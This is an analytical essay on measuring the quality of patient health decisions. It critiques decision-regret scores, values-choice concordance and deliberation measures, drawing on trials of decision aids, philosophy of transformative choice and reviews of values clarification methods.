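Frank, who believed that knee replacements never fail, also had surgery. It went perfectly, and his regret score was 0. By this measure he decided far better than Ruth, who scored 55, although she understood the risks and he didn't. If Frank had gotten the infection instead, their scores might have been reversed, even though neither decision would have changed.

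In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated others' decisions more highly when the results were good, even though the decision-makers had known the same things in either case. They called this error outcome bias. A regret questionnaire encourages people to make the same error about their own decisions, which matter much more to them.

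As with health outcomes, luck matters less in a large trial. Suppose 200 people in each group have knee surgery, and by chance four in one group and two in the other get a serious infection. If each infection adds 45 points to a person's regret score, the group averages differ by less than half a point. Outcome bias is a bigger problem when evaluators judge individuals, when trials are small, or when bad results are common.

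About two thirds of the men that van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues followed had serious urinary, bowel or sexual side effects a year after treatment for prostate cancer. Among those who had received usual care, men with serious side effects averaged 23.9 on the Decision Regret Scale and the rest averaged 12.8. That 11-point gap is more than three times the difference between the men who had a decision aid and the men who didn't. Some of the gap may reflect poor decisions, since a man who suffers badly from incontinence may have picked the wrong treatment for him. But the score can't be used to tell him apart from a man who chose well and was unlucky.

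Mood and general health also affect the answers. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that patients with high regret more often had poor physical and mental health, and suggests that personality and social circumstances may also matter. A depressed person may regret most of her decisions, including good ones.

Adaptation works in the opposite direction, by lowering regret. If Ruth ends up with a stiff knee, she may take up swimming, stop missing her long walks and conclude that surgery was for the best. People also protect themselves by revising their account of the decision. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues cite a suggestion that patients with problems after treatment may come to believe they had little choice. In their data, men who felt less responsible for the decision tended to have more option regret (r = −0.40). Perhaps taking responsibility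 protects people from regret, or perhaps people who regret a choice prefer to think that somebody else made it. Either way, a regret score near zero is weak evidence of a good decision, because somebody who had come to terms with a bad one would also score near zero.

People don't foresee how well they will cope. In a 2004 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, subway riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel about narrowly missing a train than about missing it by a wide margin. The researchers thought this was because people underestimate how well they avoid blaming themselves. The size of the error may be different for a failed operation, but the finding is still a reason to measure regret at follow-up rather than rely on patients' predictions. It is also a reason not to ask Ruth in a decision aid which treatment she would regret more, since she might turn down surgery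 to avoid regret that would have been milder than she feared.

### Three months or a year

The clearest sign that timing matters comes from Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid*. They randomized 156 men with early prostate cancer to two versions of a computerized decision aid. Seventy-five men received only structured information, while the other 81 also completed two exercises in which they ranked the attributes that affected their decision and used bars to set the attributes' relative weights.

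An earlier conference abstract, *The Impact of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid* (Feldman-Stewart, Brundage and colleagues, 2010), reports the averages. A higher score on each scale means more of what it measures.

| Measure | When | Information only | Information and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict (13 to 65) | Before using the aid | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| | Immediately after using it | 26.6 | 25.8 |
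| Satisfaction with preparation (8 to 40) | Just after deciding | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| | More than a year later | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| Regret (5 to 25) | Three months after treatment | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| | More than a year later | 8.5 | 7.2 |

The gap in regret grew from 2.5 points to 6.5 on the usual 0–100 scale. If the researchers had stopped at three months, they would have concluded that the exercises made no difference to regret. The gap grew because average regret rose among the men who had only the information and stayed the same among the others. Men who had already weighed the side effects against the benefits may have been less troubled when the side effects persisted, but the trial did not test this.

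The result is fragile because the p-value for the later difference in regret was 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and the researchers had compared several outcomes at several times. More of the men who did the exercises were married (86 percent, against 72 percent), and married men may experience the consequences of prostate treatment differently from unmarried men. Since both groups had a decision aid, the trial also can't show whether having an aid reduces regret.

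Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues compared a decision aid with usual care among 240 men, and set out two opposing predictions about regret. Decision justification theory holds that people later ask themselves whether a choice was justified, so a careful decision should lead to less regret. The other view is that patients are vulnerable and may not want responsibility for what goes wrong, so involving them could increase regret, especially when treatment goes badly.

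The aid involved more of the men in the decision (95 percent, against 83 percent with usual care). Average regret was 14.2 with the aid and 15.7 with usual care at six months, and 16.1 and 19.4 at twelve months. The gap again widened over time, though chance could explain it at both points. Among men with serious side effects, average regret at twelve months was 17.8 with the aid and 23.9 without it (p = 0.061). This difference is in the direction that decision justification theory predicts, and it doesn't support the fear that an aid leads patients with bad outcomes to blame themselves. In a further exploratory analysis of men with side effects, the aid was associated with lower option regret if their cancer was of intermediate or high risk, but slightly higher option regret if it was of low risk.

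Regret can be measured too early or too late. Three months after a knee replacement, Ruth might still be in the worst of her recovery, with most of the benefit to come, so a questionnaire then could overstate her eventual regret. After five years she would know much more about the result, but she would also have had time to get used to it, and other events would have affected her knee and her mood. Researchers can at least fix the dates in advance and measure more than once, as both prostate trials did.

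### When the choice changes the person who judges it

Someone who allows for luck and waits long enough may still be a poor judge of her decision if it has changed what she cares about. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines this problem in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). People often conclude that they should do something because they'll be glad they did it. This reasoning seems to work when Harman stays in to write a paper instead of going to a film, but it fails for a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can correctly predict that she will love her child and won't wish she had waited. Her gladness will be reasonable and involve no false beliefs. She should still wait, because her life would go much better if she did.

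Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference for it later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse at judging value. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because a belief is supposed to be true, and the truth doesn't change. But preferences depend partly on attachments, which do change. The mother's later preference depends on her love for a particular child, and at fourteen she doesn't yet have that child to love. If she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would be glad of that too.

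Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice does not reliably show which choice is better. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and only just manages. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and Mary knows she should not have one. But if she had the child, she would find the thought that the child might not have existed unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. She would therefore approve more strongly of the worse choice. An evaluator who compares average regret between two trial groups is comparing degrees of approval in the same way.

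L. A. Paul argues that people can't always know in advance what they are choosing. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They love it, urge you to join them, and say that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul doubts that you should rely on their word alone, because they now have vampires' preferences. Her real examples include having a first child and, for someone deaf from birth, getting a cochlear implant. Each teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise, so she has to choose without knowing what the outcome will be like. Each may also change her values, and so change how she later judges the choice. Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. That may help a person decide, but it gives an evaluator nothing to measure.

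The same problem affects attempts to influence people. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people by how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but she may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed her values. A decision aid that quietly pushed people toward a life-changing treatment could likewise produce low regret scores because the treatment changed their values. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts that people can justify making a decision for someone else by predicting that the other person will be glad of it.

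Harman also offers one of the best defenses of judging decisions by later regret. She thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was right, and that it fails as evidence only in certain conditions, such as when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for a particular person, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Knee surgery rarely leads to a new attachment or changes patients so much that they can't identify with who they would have been without it. If Ruth is glad because she can walk without pain, she is glad for the same reason that made surgery worth having. Her evidence may still mislead her, because she never finds out how well exercise would have worked.

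The objection also applies more to gladness than to regret. Harman considers the principle that a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of her cases is a counterexample. She leaves open whether there are others, for example if a person could have a reasonable aversion to something that was best for her. Until someone produces such a case, if people often regret one option and are glad they chose the other, that remains a strong reason to prefer the second, provided that luck and poor information don't explain the difference.

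Other philosophers reply to Paul that people can learn enough from those who have already had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa about a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul answers that a person who relies on such reports is not choosing by what the experience would be like for her. This objection is serious for personal decisions but matters less to an evaluator, who relies on other people's reports anyway. Sarah Moss raises a more troublesome point for evaluators, which is that a person may unknowingly belong to a group for whom the usual odds don't hold.

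Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that neither a person's earlier values nor their later ones should be decisive. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves* reports his comparison of the present self to a head of department, who holds a rotating post and may favour her own projects a little but must also serve her colleagues.

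Suppose a man who has been deaf from birth rates life with an implant at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 7. If he has the implant, he will come to rate life with it at 9. If he doesn't, he will still rate life without it at 7. Pettigrew's method takes a weighted average of the ratings given by his present and future selves. With equal weights, the implant scores 6.5, which is below the 7 for life without it. With 70 percent of the weight on his future self, it scores 7.5, which is above 7. A regret scale puts all the weight on the later self, so it compares 9 with 7, while a concordance score based on his present values compares 4 with 7. Pettigrew's method allows any weighting between these two, but somebody has to set the weights. It also requires a 7 before the operation to mean the same as a 7 after it, which is hard to check. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future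 self as if he were somebody else.

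## Judging how the person deliberated

The deaf man in Pettigrew's example can rate life with an implant before he decides whether to have one, but Ruth may not be able to rate life with a new knee in advance. She has never had to compare weeks of recovery with years of moderate pain, and she may find out how she feels about that trade-off only while she is deciding. If so, she had no earlier values for her choice to match, and an evaluator would have to judge how well she thought about the decision.

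In *Deliberation before determination*, Elwyn and Miron-Shatz (2009) divide a decision into the deliberation, the act of choosing (which they call determination) and the outcomes that follow. They propose judging the deliberation, and they are wary of measures that rely on hindsight. *Making a decision about trial participation*, which applies their idea to patients joining clinical trials, gives the example of someone who believes the trial gave her the treatment she wanted. She may look back more favourably on her decision to join, even if she is wrong about which treatment she received.

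On this account, Ruth deliberates well if she feels she knows enough, works through her emotions about the treatments and imagines how she would feel living with each. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz let her judge whether she knows enough because they object to experts prescribing what she must know. The drawback is that people can feel they know enough when they are misinformed, like Frank, who believes that knee replacements never fail.

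Hilary Bekker, who preferred "informed uptake" for bowel screening, has a stricter standard that an observer can check. In a 1999 review, she and her colleagues defined an informed decision as a reasoned choice that uses relevant information about the good and bad points of every possible course of action and accords with the person's beliefs. Frank fails because he has ignored the bad points of surgery. Ruth passes, whichever treatment she chooses, if she has considered the drawbacks of the one she likes and the merits of the other, and has related both to her own life. A later infection would not change that judgment.

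### How people construct preferences

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it in response to a question instead of retrieving it from memory. Much of the evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. People compared two bets of similar average value, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one, so the two answers cannot both have come from one stored ranking. A common explanation is that people focus more on the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

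*Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* describes a similar change in discussion groups. Some participants at first rejected the idea that cost should matter at all, but after discussion most accepted that it had to matter to some extent. The researchers borrow a comparison from John Payne, James Bettman and colleagues, who liken asking about preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the questions help build the values they are meant to uncover.

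The theory allows for stable general values. Ruth has disliked pain all her life and can say so when asked. But she may have to construct trade-offs, such as how many weeks of recovery she would accept for a given reduction in pain. Most ways of calculating concordance depend on such trade-offs.

### Three trials in which the exercise changed the answer

If people construct their answers, different exercises should lead them to report different values. Three randomized trials on cancer screening tested this. In *Conjoint Analysis Versus Rating and Ranking for Values Elicitation and Clarification* (Pignone, Brenner and colleagues, 2011), adults received basic information about bowel screening, then either rated and ranked six attributes of the tests or made 16 choices between invented tests. Two larger online trials in the United States and Australia added a third group, who saw only a balance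 sheet, a table of the options' main attributes. *Comparing three techniques for eliciting patient values for decision making* (Pignone, Howard and colleagues, 2013) studied the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and *Comparing 3 Values Clarification Methods for Colorectal Cancer Screening Decision-Making* (Brenner, Howard and colleagues, 2013) studied bowel screening.

The table gives the share of each group for whom lowering the risk from the cancer was the most important attribute.

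| Trial | Balance sheet | Rating and ranking | Choices between invented tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel screening, 104 adults | Not tested | 76% | 56% |
| PSA test, 911 men | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Bowel screening, 920 adults | 55% | 70% | 49% |

Part of the gap in the first trial could come from how the researchers identified the top attribute. They took it directly from people's rankings in one group but estimated it with a statistical model in the other. In the two later trials, after finishing the exercise, everyone answered the same question about what mattered most, and gaps of about 20 percentage points remained. Because the researchers assigned people to the exercises at random, the exercises must have changed many of the answers.

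This is a problem for any reference standard for values, meaning the record of a person's values that researchers compare with the person's choice. Suppose a researcher expects men who care most about avoiding death from prostate cancer to want the PSA test, and all other men to decline it. About three quarters of the men in each trial group intended to have the test. Even if those intentions were unrelated to the men's stated values, 52 percent of the rating group would count as concordant, against 42 percent of the group that chose between invented tests. The ten-point gap would come entirely from the exercise used to record values. A trial comparing two decision aids could report such a gap as a benefit if each aid used its own exercise.

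The men also chose between two unnamed options, one with the attributes of PSA screening and the other with those of no screening. Among the men who had worked through choices between invented tests, 20 percent preferred the screening option, but 74 percent intended to have a PSA test. So at least half of this group intended to have a test whose description they had just rejected. The familiar name may have reassured them, or they may have cared about something the description left out, such as their doctor's advice. Neither answer is obviously a man's real preference.

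Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, in *Making Better Decisions*, point out that how patients are asked about their preferences can also change which treatment a decision analysis recommends. They conclude that designers should help patients construct their preferences well rather than merely measure them. This is sensible advice for someone building an aid, but it helps an evaluator less, because she still needs a way to tell a well-constructed preference from a badly constructed one.

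Part of the shift may come from an ambiguity in the question. If a researcher asks how important it is to avoid dying of prostate cancer, a man may think about how bad such a death would be, or about how much the difference between the options matters to him. A choice between invented tests makes him compare differences in risk, while a ranking may encourage him to think about death in general. Screening lowers his chance of dying of the disease only slightly, so he could consistently rank death first and still believe that the reduction was not worth the harms. Researchers could avoid some of the instability by asking about specific differences, such as "two fewer deaths in 1,000 men", instead of attributes in the abstract.

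### When researchers record values

The timing of the question matters as well as its form, because people can adjust their reasons to fit what they think they chose. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the rounds, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of 354 such rounds, and the figure was no more than 26 percent even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. One participant mentioned liking the woman's earrings, although the woman in the photograph originally chosen was not wearing any.

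Ordinary patient data could not show this as clearly, because a woman whose stated goals fit her treatment may have held those goals all along. In this experiment, the experimenter decided which face each person had to defend. But the choice had no consequences, and people rarely think about strangers' faces for long. Someone who has spent weeks choosing between two operations probably knows her reasons better, so the experiment shows that people can invent reasons but doesn't measure how often patients do.

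Even a modest tendency of this kind would distort a concordance score. Suppose 60 of 100 patients choose in line with the values they held beforehand, and half of the other 40 later change their ratings to fit their treatment. Researchers who ask afterwards will find that 80 are concordant. The calculation is circular because the choice helped produce the values it is judged against.

Asking patients what matters to them before they choose does not fully solve the problem. As people lean towards an option, they may see its strengths as more important and its weaknesses as less important, which psychologists call coherence shifting. A patient who already leans towards surgery might rate pain relief highly because she wants the operation. In *Preference Construction in Difficult Multi-Attribute Health Decisions*, Shreeves (2020) studied this effect in treatment decisions.

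Each possible time for recording values has a different weakness.

| When researchers ask | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person uses the aid | The aid cannot have influenced the answer | The person may not yet have a view on unfamiliar attributes |
| After the aid but before the choice | The person knows what the options involve | The aid may have shaped both the values and the choice |
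| After the choice | The person has settled on an option | She may have changed her stated values to fit it |

Developers usually put the values clarification exercise between the information and the choice, according to *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* (van Til, Peay and Osman, 2026). Fagerlin and colleagues similarly found that 85 percent of these methods came after the information about the options. This order is sensible if the information is fair. But if an aid opens with a moving interview about life without knee pain and mentions recovery in a single line, Ruth might rate pain relief higher as a result and then choose surgery, and her choice would look concordant. If the aid also calculates the best option from her ratings, she can adjust the sliders until it recommends what she already wanted.

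Asking people about their values before and after they use the aid would show how far it had moved those values, but not whether people had learned something or given in to persuasion. Researchers could examine that by randomly varying features that should not matter, such as the order in which the aid presents the two treatments. If the order alone changes people's values, their answers reflect the presentation.

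Sepucha and colleagues describe a disagreement about when to measure the decision process. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz want to measure it before and immediately after people use an aid. Researchers who follow differentiation and consolidation theory want to also measure later. According to that theory, people keep interpreting a decision after they make it, so researchers miss part of how people decide if they stop measuring at the choice. The two positions are compatible if researchers treat later answers as evidence of how people came to terms with a decision, not as a record of the values behind it.

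### What process measures record

Process measures need no reference standard because they do not compare the choice with anything. In the Preparation for Decision Making Scale, people rate how much a decision aid helped them recognise that they had a decision to make, think about which pros and cons mattered most, organise their thoughts and prepare to talk to a doctor. They answer ten questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). Researchers convert the average answer to a score from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25.

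This scale covers four of the five parts of a good process under the IPDAS criteria, the most of any instrument in the trials that Sepucha and colleagues reviewed. It lacks only questions on whether people feel informed about the options. But just two of the 86 trials used it to measure any of the four parts.

The scale measures how much people think the aid helped, not how well they deliberated. Someone who had already compared both treatments carefully might answer "not at all" to every item and score 0. People who received no aid also have nothing to rate, so researchers can't easily use the scale to compare them with people who received one.

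On deliberation scales, people report on their own thinking, such as whether they weighed the pros and cons of accepting a test against those of declining it. People in any group can answer these questions. But most people probably believe that they thought about an important decision, and few want to admit that they did not. A scale that nearly everyone passes, as in the study of prenatal blood tests, can do little to distinguish a good aid from a poor one.

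Researchers can instead ask people to say what they are thinking while they decide, then code the transcript. In *Why values elicitation techniques enable people to make informed decisions*, Abhyankar, Bekker and colleagues (2011) did this with 30 healthy women at a British university. Each woman imagined having breast cancer and chose between joining a clinical trial and having standard treatment. One group received only information, a second also did an implicit values task, and a third did an explicit one.

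The coding distinguishes repeating a fact from using it. If Ruth says, "Recovery takes several weeks," she has only repeated the leaflet, but if she adds that several weeks would be hard because she lives alone, she has evaluated the fact by what matters to her. Women who did the explicit task evaluated more of the information this way than women in the other two groups. They also reported less ambivalence, less uncertainty and clearer values.

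None of the 30 women changed her preference because of a values task, but the transcripts suggest that the explicit task changed how women reasoned. This is good evidence that process measures can detect something that other measures, such as preference, miss. However, each group had only about ten women, and their decision was hypothetical. The finding may also partly reflect the instructions, because women who have just completed an exercise on their values are likely to mention values whether or not those values influence the decision.

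Coding speech is slow, and people may reason more carefully when somebody is listening to them think aloud. Recordings of ordinary consultations reduce that problem but miss whatever the patient thinks about at home. Only one of the 86 trials used coded recordings. Nearly all the others relied on questionnaires, so most of what researchers know about deliberation comes from people's own accounts of their thinking. The experiment with the switched photographs gives reason to doubt such accounts, because the participants sincerely described reasoning that had not taken place.

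### Good thinking and good choices

Even an accurate record of Ruth's thinking would measure the quality of her decision only if better thinking led to better choices. In *Evaluations of Decision Support Tools Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput object that Elwyn and Miron-Shatz separate deliberation from the act of choosing but then judge only the deliberation. Suppose Ruth spends a month weighing the treatments and comes to favour exercise. The hospital then offers her a slot on Tuesday after a cancellation, and she takes it because refusing feels ungrateful. Her deliberation was excellent but had little effect on her choice.

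Dowie and colleagues want decision aids to combine evidence and preferences by calculation and to give an opinion on the best option. They admit that this is their own preference and that every measure of decision quality reflects the preferences and interests of the people who design it. They also complain that researchers have never compared deliberation with other methods as strictly as they would test a drug. The complaint has some force, but calculation still faces the problem of constructed preferences, because it needs weights for the attributes, and the screening trials show that these can depend heavily on the exercise used to elicit them.

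More analysis can also make choices worse. In an experiment that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1993, students looked at two kinds of poster and chose one to take home. Some first had to think about why they liked or disliked each poster. They tended to choose a different kind from the other students, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if those features had little to do with their first reaction. They suggest that the first reaction returns once the effect of the analysis wears off.

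The same could happen to Ruth. She can easily write "six weeks of recovery" in a list of pros and cons, but may find it hard to express a dread of depending on her daughter. Someone coding the transcript would give her credit for discussing recovery even if the dread mattered more. But there are good reasons not to apply the poster result directly to medicine. Fagerlin and colleagues note that most studies of this kind concern hypothetical or familiar choices, and that little research has tested whether intuition works for new and complex health decisions. Ruth can't tell at a glance how she feels about a complication rate, as a student can with a picture, and whatever instinct she has about surgery may come from a single neighbour's story.

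Witteman and colleagues therefore do not require values clarification to produce full rational deliberation, which they consider desirable in some situations but not others. This is reasonable, but it makes process measures harder to use. If the right amount of analysis depends on the person and the decision, a higher deliberation score is not always better, and researchers need other evidence to tell when it is. Fagerlin and colleagues' review found that values clarification improved the decision process in five of the eight trials that measured it. Too few trials had measured other outcomes to show whether it had further benefits.

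### Options on a par

Suppose Ruth has deliberated well, knows her values and still doesn't think that either treatment is better for her. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that options like these are not always equally good. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the better option. Now suppose the hospital shortens the recovery from surgery by a day. The improved surgery is clearly better than the original, but Ruth may still not find it better than exercise. If she doesn't, the two treatments were not equal to begin with.

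One explanation is that one treatment is better for her and she doesn't know which. Another is that the treatments are too different to compare. Chang argues against the second explanation by starting with a much worse alternative, which here could be an operation that relieves almost no pain. Exercise is plainly better than that operation, so the two can be compared. Suppose the operation is then improved in tiny steps until it is as good as the real one. Chang thinks a tiny improvement cannot make two comparable options incomparable, so exercise and the real operation must be comparable too. If neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

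Critics can question the tiny steps, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. John Broome, another philosopher, attributes such cases to vagueness. On his view, it is indeterminate whether surgery is better than exercise for Ruth, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. An evaluator does not have to settle this dispute, because it would be wrong to mark Ruth down for choosing either treatment, whether the two are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked.

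Most concordance scores cannot allow for this. A weighted sum gives each treatment a number, so one must score higher or the two must tie. Treating small differences as ties would help with near-equipoise, where a modest improvement to one option would settle the choice. But options on a par can remain so after an improvement, so no single margin will identify them. Researchers could ask Ruth whether a recovery one day shorter, or a week shorter, would decide it for her. If even a week made no difference, they could record that either choice fits her values, though they would have to watch for people who give that answer because they haven't thought about the question.

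A concordance score can still be informative when some options are on a par. It can show that a person avoided a treatment that was worse for her however she weighed the attributes. In a large randomized trial, counting people who could reasonably choose either treatment as mismatched would make a real difference between the groups harder to see, but it wouldn't create a false one. Parity also weakens the objection that good deliberation may end in a bad choice. When two options are on a par, neither is the wrong choice, so the quality of the person's deliberation may be the only thing left to judge.

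Chang adds that a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. Ruth might choose surgery, resolve to become a keen walker again and care more about mobility from then on. If a researcher asked about her values a year later, she would give the same answer as someone who had merely rationalised her operation. A change in values after a choice is therefore not always a sign of self-deception, but the changed values are still useless as a record of why she chose.

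### Values that are stable enough

Supporters of concordance can accept that people construct their preferences and still defend the measure. Ruth's values have to favor the same treatment when researchers ask about them in different reasonable ways, and keep favoring it until she acts on them. She may have formed those values only when she thought about her knee, and they may change later in her life.

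How stable a patient's values need to be depends on the decision. The weighted sum favoured exercise for Ruth whatever rating she gave pain relief, so a researcher doesn't need to know exactly how much it matters to her. Another patient might rate pain relief 9 and the other two attributes 3 each. The same calculation gives both treatments 10.2 points, so raising her rating for surgical risk by one point would favour exercise, and lowering it by one would favour surgery. Her values would have to be much more precise than Ruth's before a researcher could call her choice a mismatch.

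The screening trials partly support this defence. Brenner and colleagues found that the exercise changed which attribute people called most important but made no meaningful difference to which unnamed bowel test they preferred. In the PSA trial, 44 percent of men preferred the unnamed screening option after the balance sheet, compared with 20 percent after the choices between invented tests, but intentions to have the real test were about the same. The steady intentions might mean that the men's underlying values were stable. But more than 40 percent had had a PSA test in the past year, so the men might instead have made up their minds long before and paid little attention to the exercise.

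Researchers could test stability directly by recording people's values with two different exercises before the choice. They would count a mismatch only if both exercises favoured the same option and the person chose another. They would report the people whose exercises disagreed separately, because leaving them out would remove many of the patients who most need help. The number of these people could also be a useful result. A good aid should reduce it by helping some of them settle what they want, but an aid that pushed everyone towards the same answer would reduce it too.

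## Where the measures agree and disagree in trials

The weaknesses of each measure would matter less if the same aids usually did well on all the measures. Two large reviews give some evidence on this. One pools trials that compared a whole decision aid with usual care, and the other trials of the values clarification exercise alone.

### Whole decision aids against usual care

The 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, material on another topic or nothing. The main results from its 209 trials and 107,698 participants are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

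| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed values-choice congruence | 1.75 times as many people (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge, 0 to 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Feeling uninformed, 0 to 100 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | High |
| Unclear values, 0 to 100 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
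| Regret, 0 to 100 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

Every measure except regret clearly favours decision aids. The confidence interval for regret makes an average benefit of more than about three points unlikely.

People's sense of being informed improved by almost as much as their test scores in the trials, although the telephone survey of American adults found that how informed people felt was unrelated to what they knew. Both results can hold because the survey compared individuals, while the trials compare group averages. Suppose an aid raises Ruth's knowledge score by 24 points without changing how informed she feels, while Frank learns nothing but feels 20 points better informed. Their average gains are 12 points in knowledge and 10 in feeling informed, close to the review's figures, although neither of them improved on both measures.

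The results in the table also come from different sets of trials. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the congruence figure, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review, gives this as the reason for only moderate confidence in that figure. Researchers might also be more likely to publish favourable congruence results. For 100 of the 209 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had reported their outcomes selectively.

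Results also varied widely among the congruence trials. *Evidence Profile Q1*, a summary from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario, gives their heterogeneity as 92 percent, so chance explains only a small part of the variation. The figure of 1.75 is therefore an average of very different effects and a poor guide to what any particular aid will do.

### The values exercise alone

In 2021, Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials of 43 explicit values clarification methods, comparing them with no method or only an implicit one, such as a clear description of the benefits and harms. In the 11 trials they could pool for congruence, the explicit methods reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points (2 to 6).

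Decisional conflict fell by 0.20 standard deviations in the 14 trials with complete data. This figure is the gap between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores vary as much as they did in Yılmaz and colleagues' lung cancer experiment, where the standard deviation was about 14, the fall is about 3 points out of 100. Whole decision aids lowered conflict by an average of 7.2 points in the Cochrane review's 2017 edition. The exercise may therefore account for part of an aid's effect on conflict, although the two figures come from different trials.

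Multicriteria decision analysis, which calculates which option best fits a patient's values, produced more congruent choices than the other exercises (p = 0.01). The methods did not differ significantly in their effect on decisional conflict. Witteman and colleagues suggest that developers consider multicriteria analysis, but they warn that it may have done better because the exercise resembles the way researchers measure congruence.

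Suppose Ruth enters her ratings of 9, 8 and 7, and the program shows exercise therapy well ahead of surgery. If she follows the display, a researcher who applies the same calculation to the same ratings will count her choice as congruent, even if she moved the sliders at random. Following the display is a good way to use the aid if her ratings reflect what she cares about, but the congruence score does not show whether they do. A fairer test would record her values separately and judge the fit by a different rule.

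The evidence is mixed on whether showing people how the options fit their values explains the advantage. In the few trials that compared exercises directly, exercises with this feature did somewhat better. But when Witteman and colleagues divided all the pooled congruence trials by this feature, they found no significant difference. They also found no significant difference between methods that force people to make trade-offs and methods that do not.

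They also caution that studies of hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main results. Results from real and hypothetical decisions did not differ in their analyses, but they want more trials with people actually facing the decision.

### Comparing the two effects on congruence

The two reviews appear to conflict, partly because of the units they use. A whole decision aid increases congruent choices by 75 percent, while the exercise designed to produce such choices barely changes them. The 75 percent is a relative increase. According to RNAO, this Cochrane figure is based on 2,199 congruent choices among 4,860 people with an aid and 1,247 among 4,517 people with usual care. That is 45 percent against 28 percent, a difference of about 18 percentage points. The relative increase looks large because few people with usual care made congruent choices. If an exercise raised congruence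 from 80 to 84 percent, the relative increase would be only 5 percent.

The two effects, 18 points and 4 points, differ greatly even in the same units, partly because the reviews use different comparison groups. People receiving usual care in the Cochrane review's trials may have had no organised account of the options, whereas control groups in the trials of values exercises usually had one. Any congruence that comes from good information therefore adds to the effect in the Cochrane review but largely cancels out in the other.

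The two reviews also measure different outcomes. The Cochrane outcome is *informed* congruence, and its most common measure, the MMIC, includes a knowledge test. In the 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, eight of the ten pooled congruence trials used the MMIC. The 2024 review kept all 105 trials from that edition, so at least eight of its 21 congruence trials presumably tested knowledge, and several of the newer ones probably did too. Witteman and colleagues pooled the number of people whose choices matched their stated values, and not all of their trials measured knowledge.

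Whether a measure of congruence requires knowledge seems to make a large difference to the result. In the eight trials in the 2017 edition that used the MMIC, which does require it, 2.08 times as many people made congruent choices with a decision aid as with usual care. Six other trials measured congruence without considering knowledge, and the reviewers concluded that these showed no difference between aids and usual care. They left the six trials out of the pooled result because of how the trials reported congruence.

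Two of those six trials showed some signs of a benefit. In one, concordance improved faster immediately after people used the aid. In the other, on prostate cancer screening, men in the aid group who declined the test were less concerned about prostate cancer than those who asked for it. In the usual care group, concern was similar whatever the men chose. This suggests the aid led more men to act on their concerns, although the trial reported no overall difference in congruence.

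A rough calculation suggests that knowledge alone could account for nearly all of the Cochrane effect. Suppose that 70 percent of people act in line with their attitude, regardless of what they know or whether they use an aid. For 28 percent of the usual care group to count as making an informed choice, about 39 percent must pass the knowledge test. If knowledge scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an aid raises everyone's score by the average of 11.9 points, about 63 percent would pass and 44 percent would make an informed choice. The actual figure in the decision aid groups was 45 percent.

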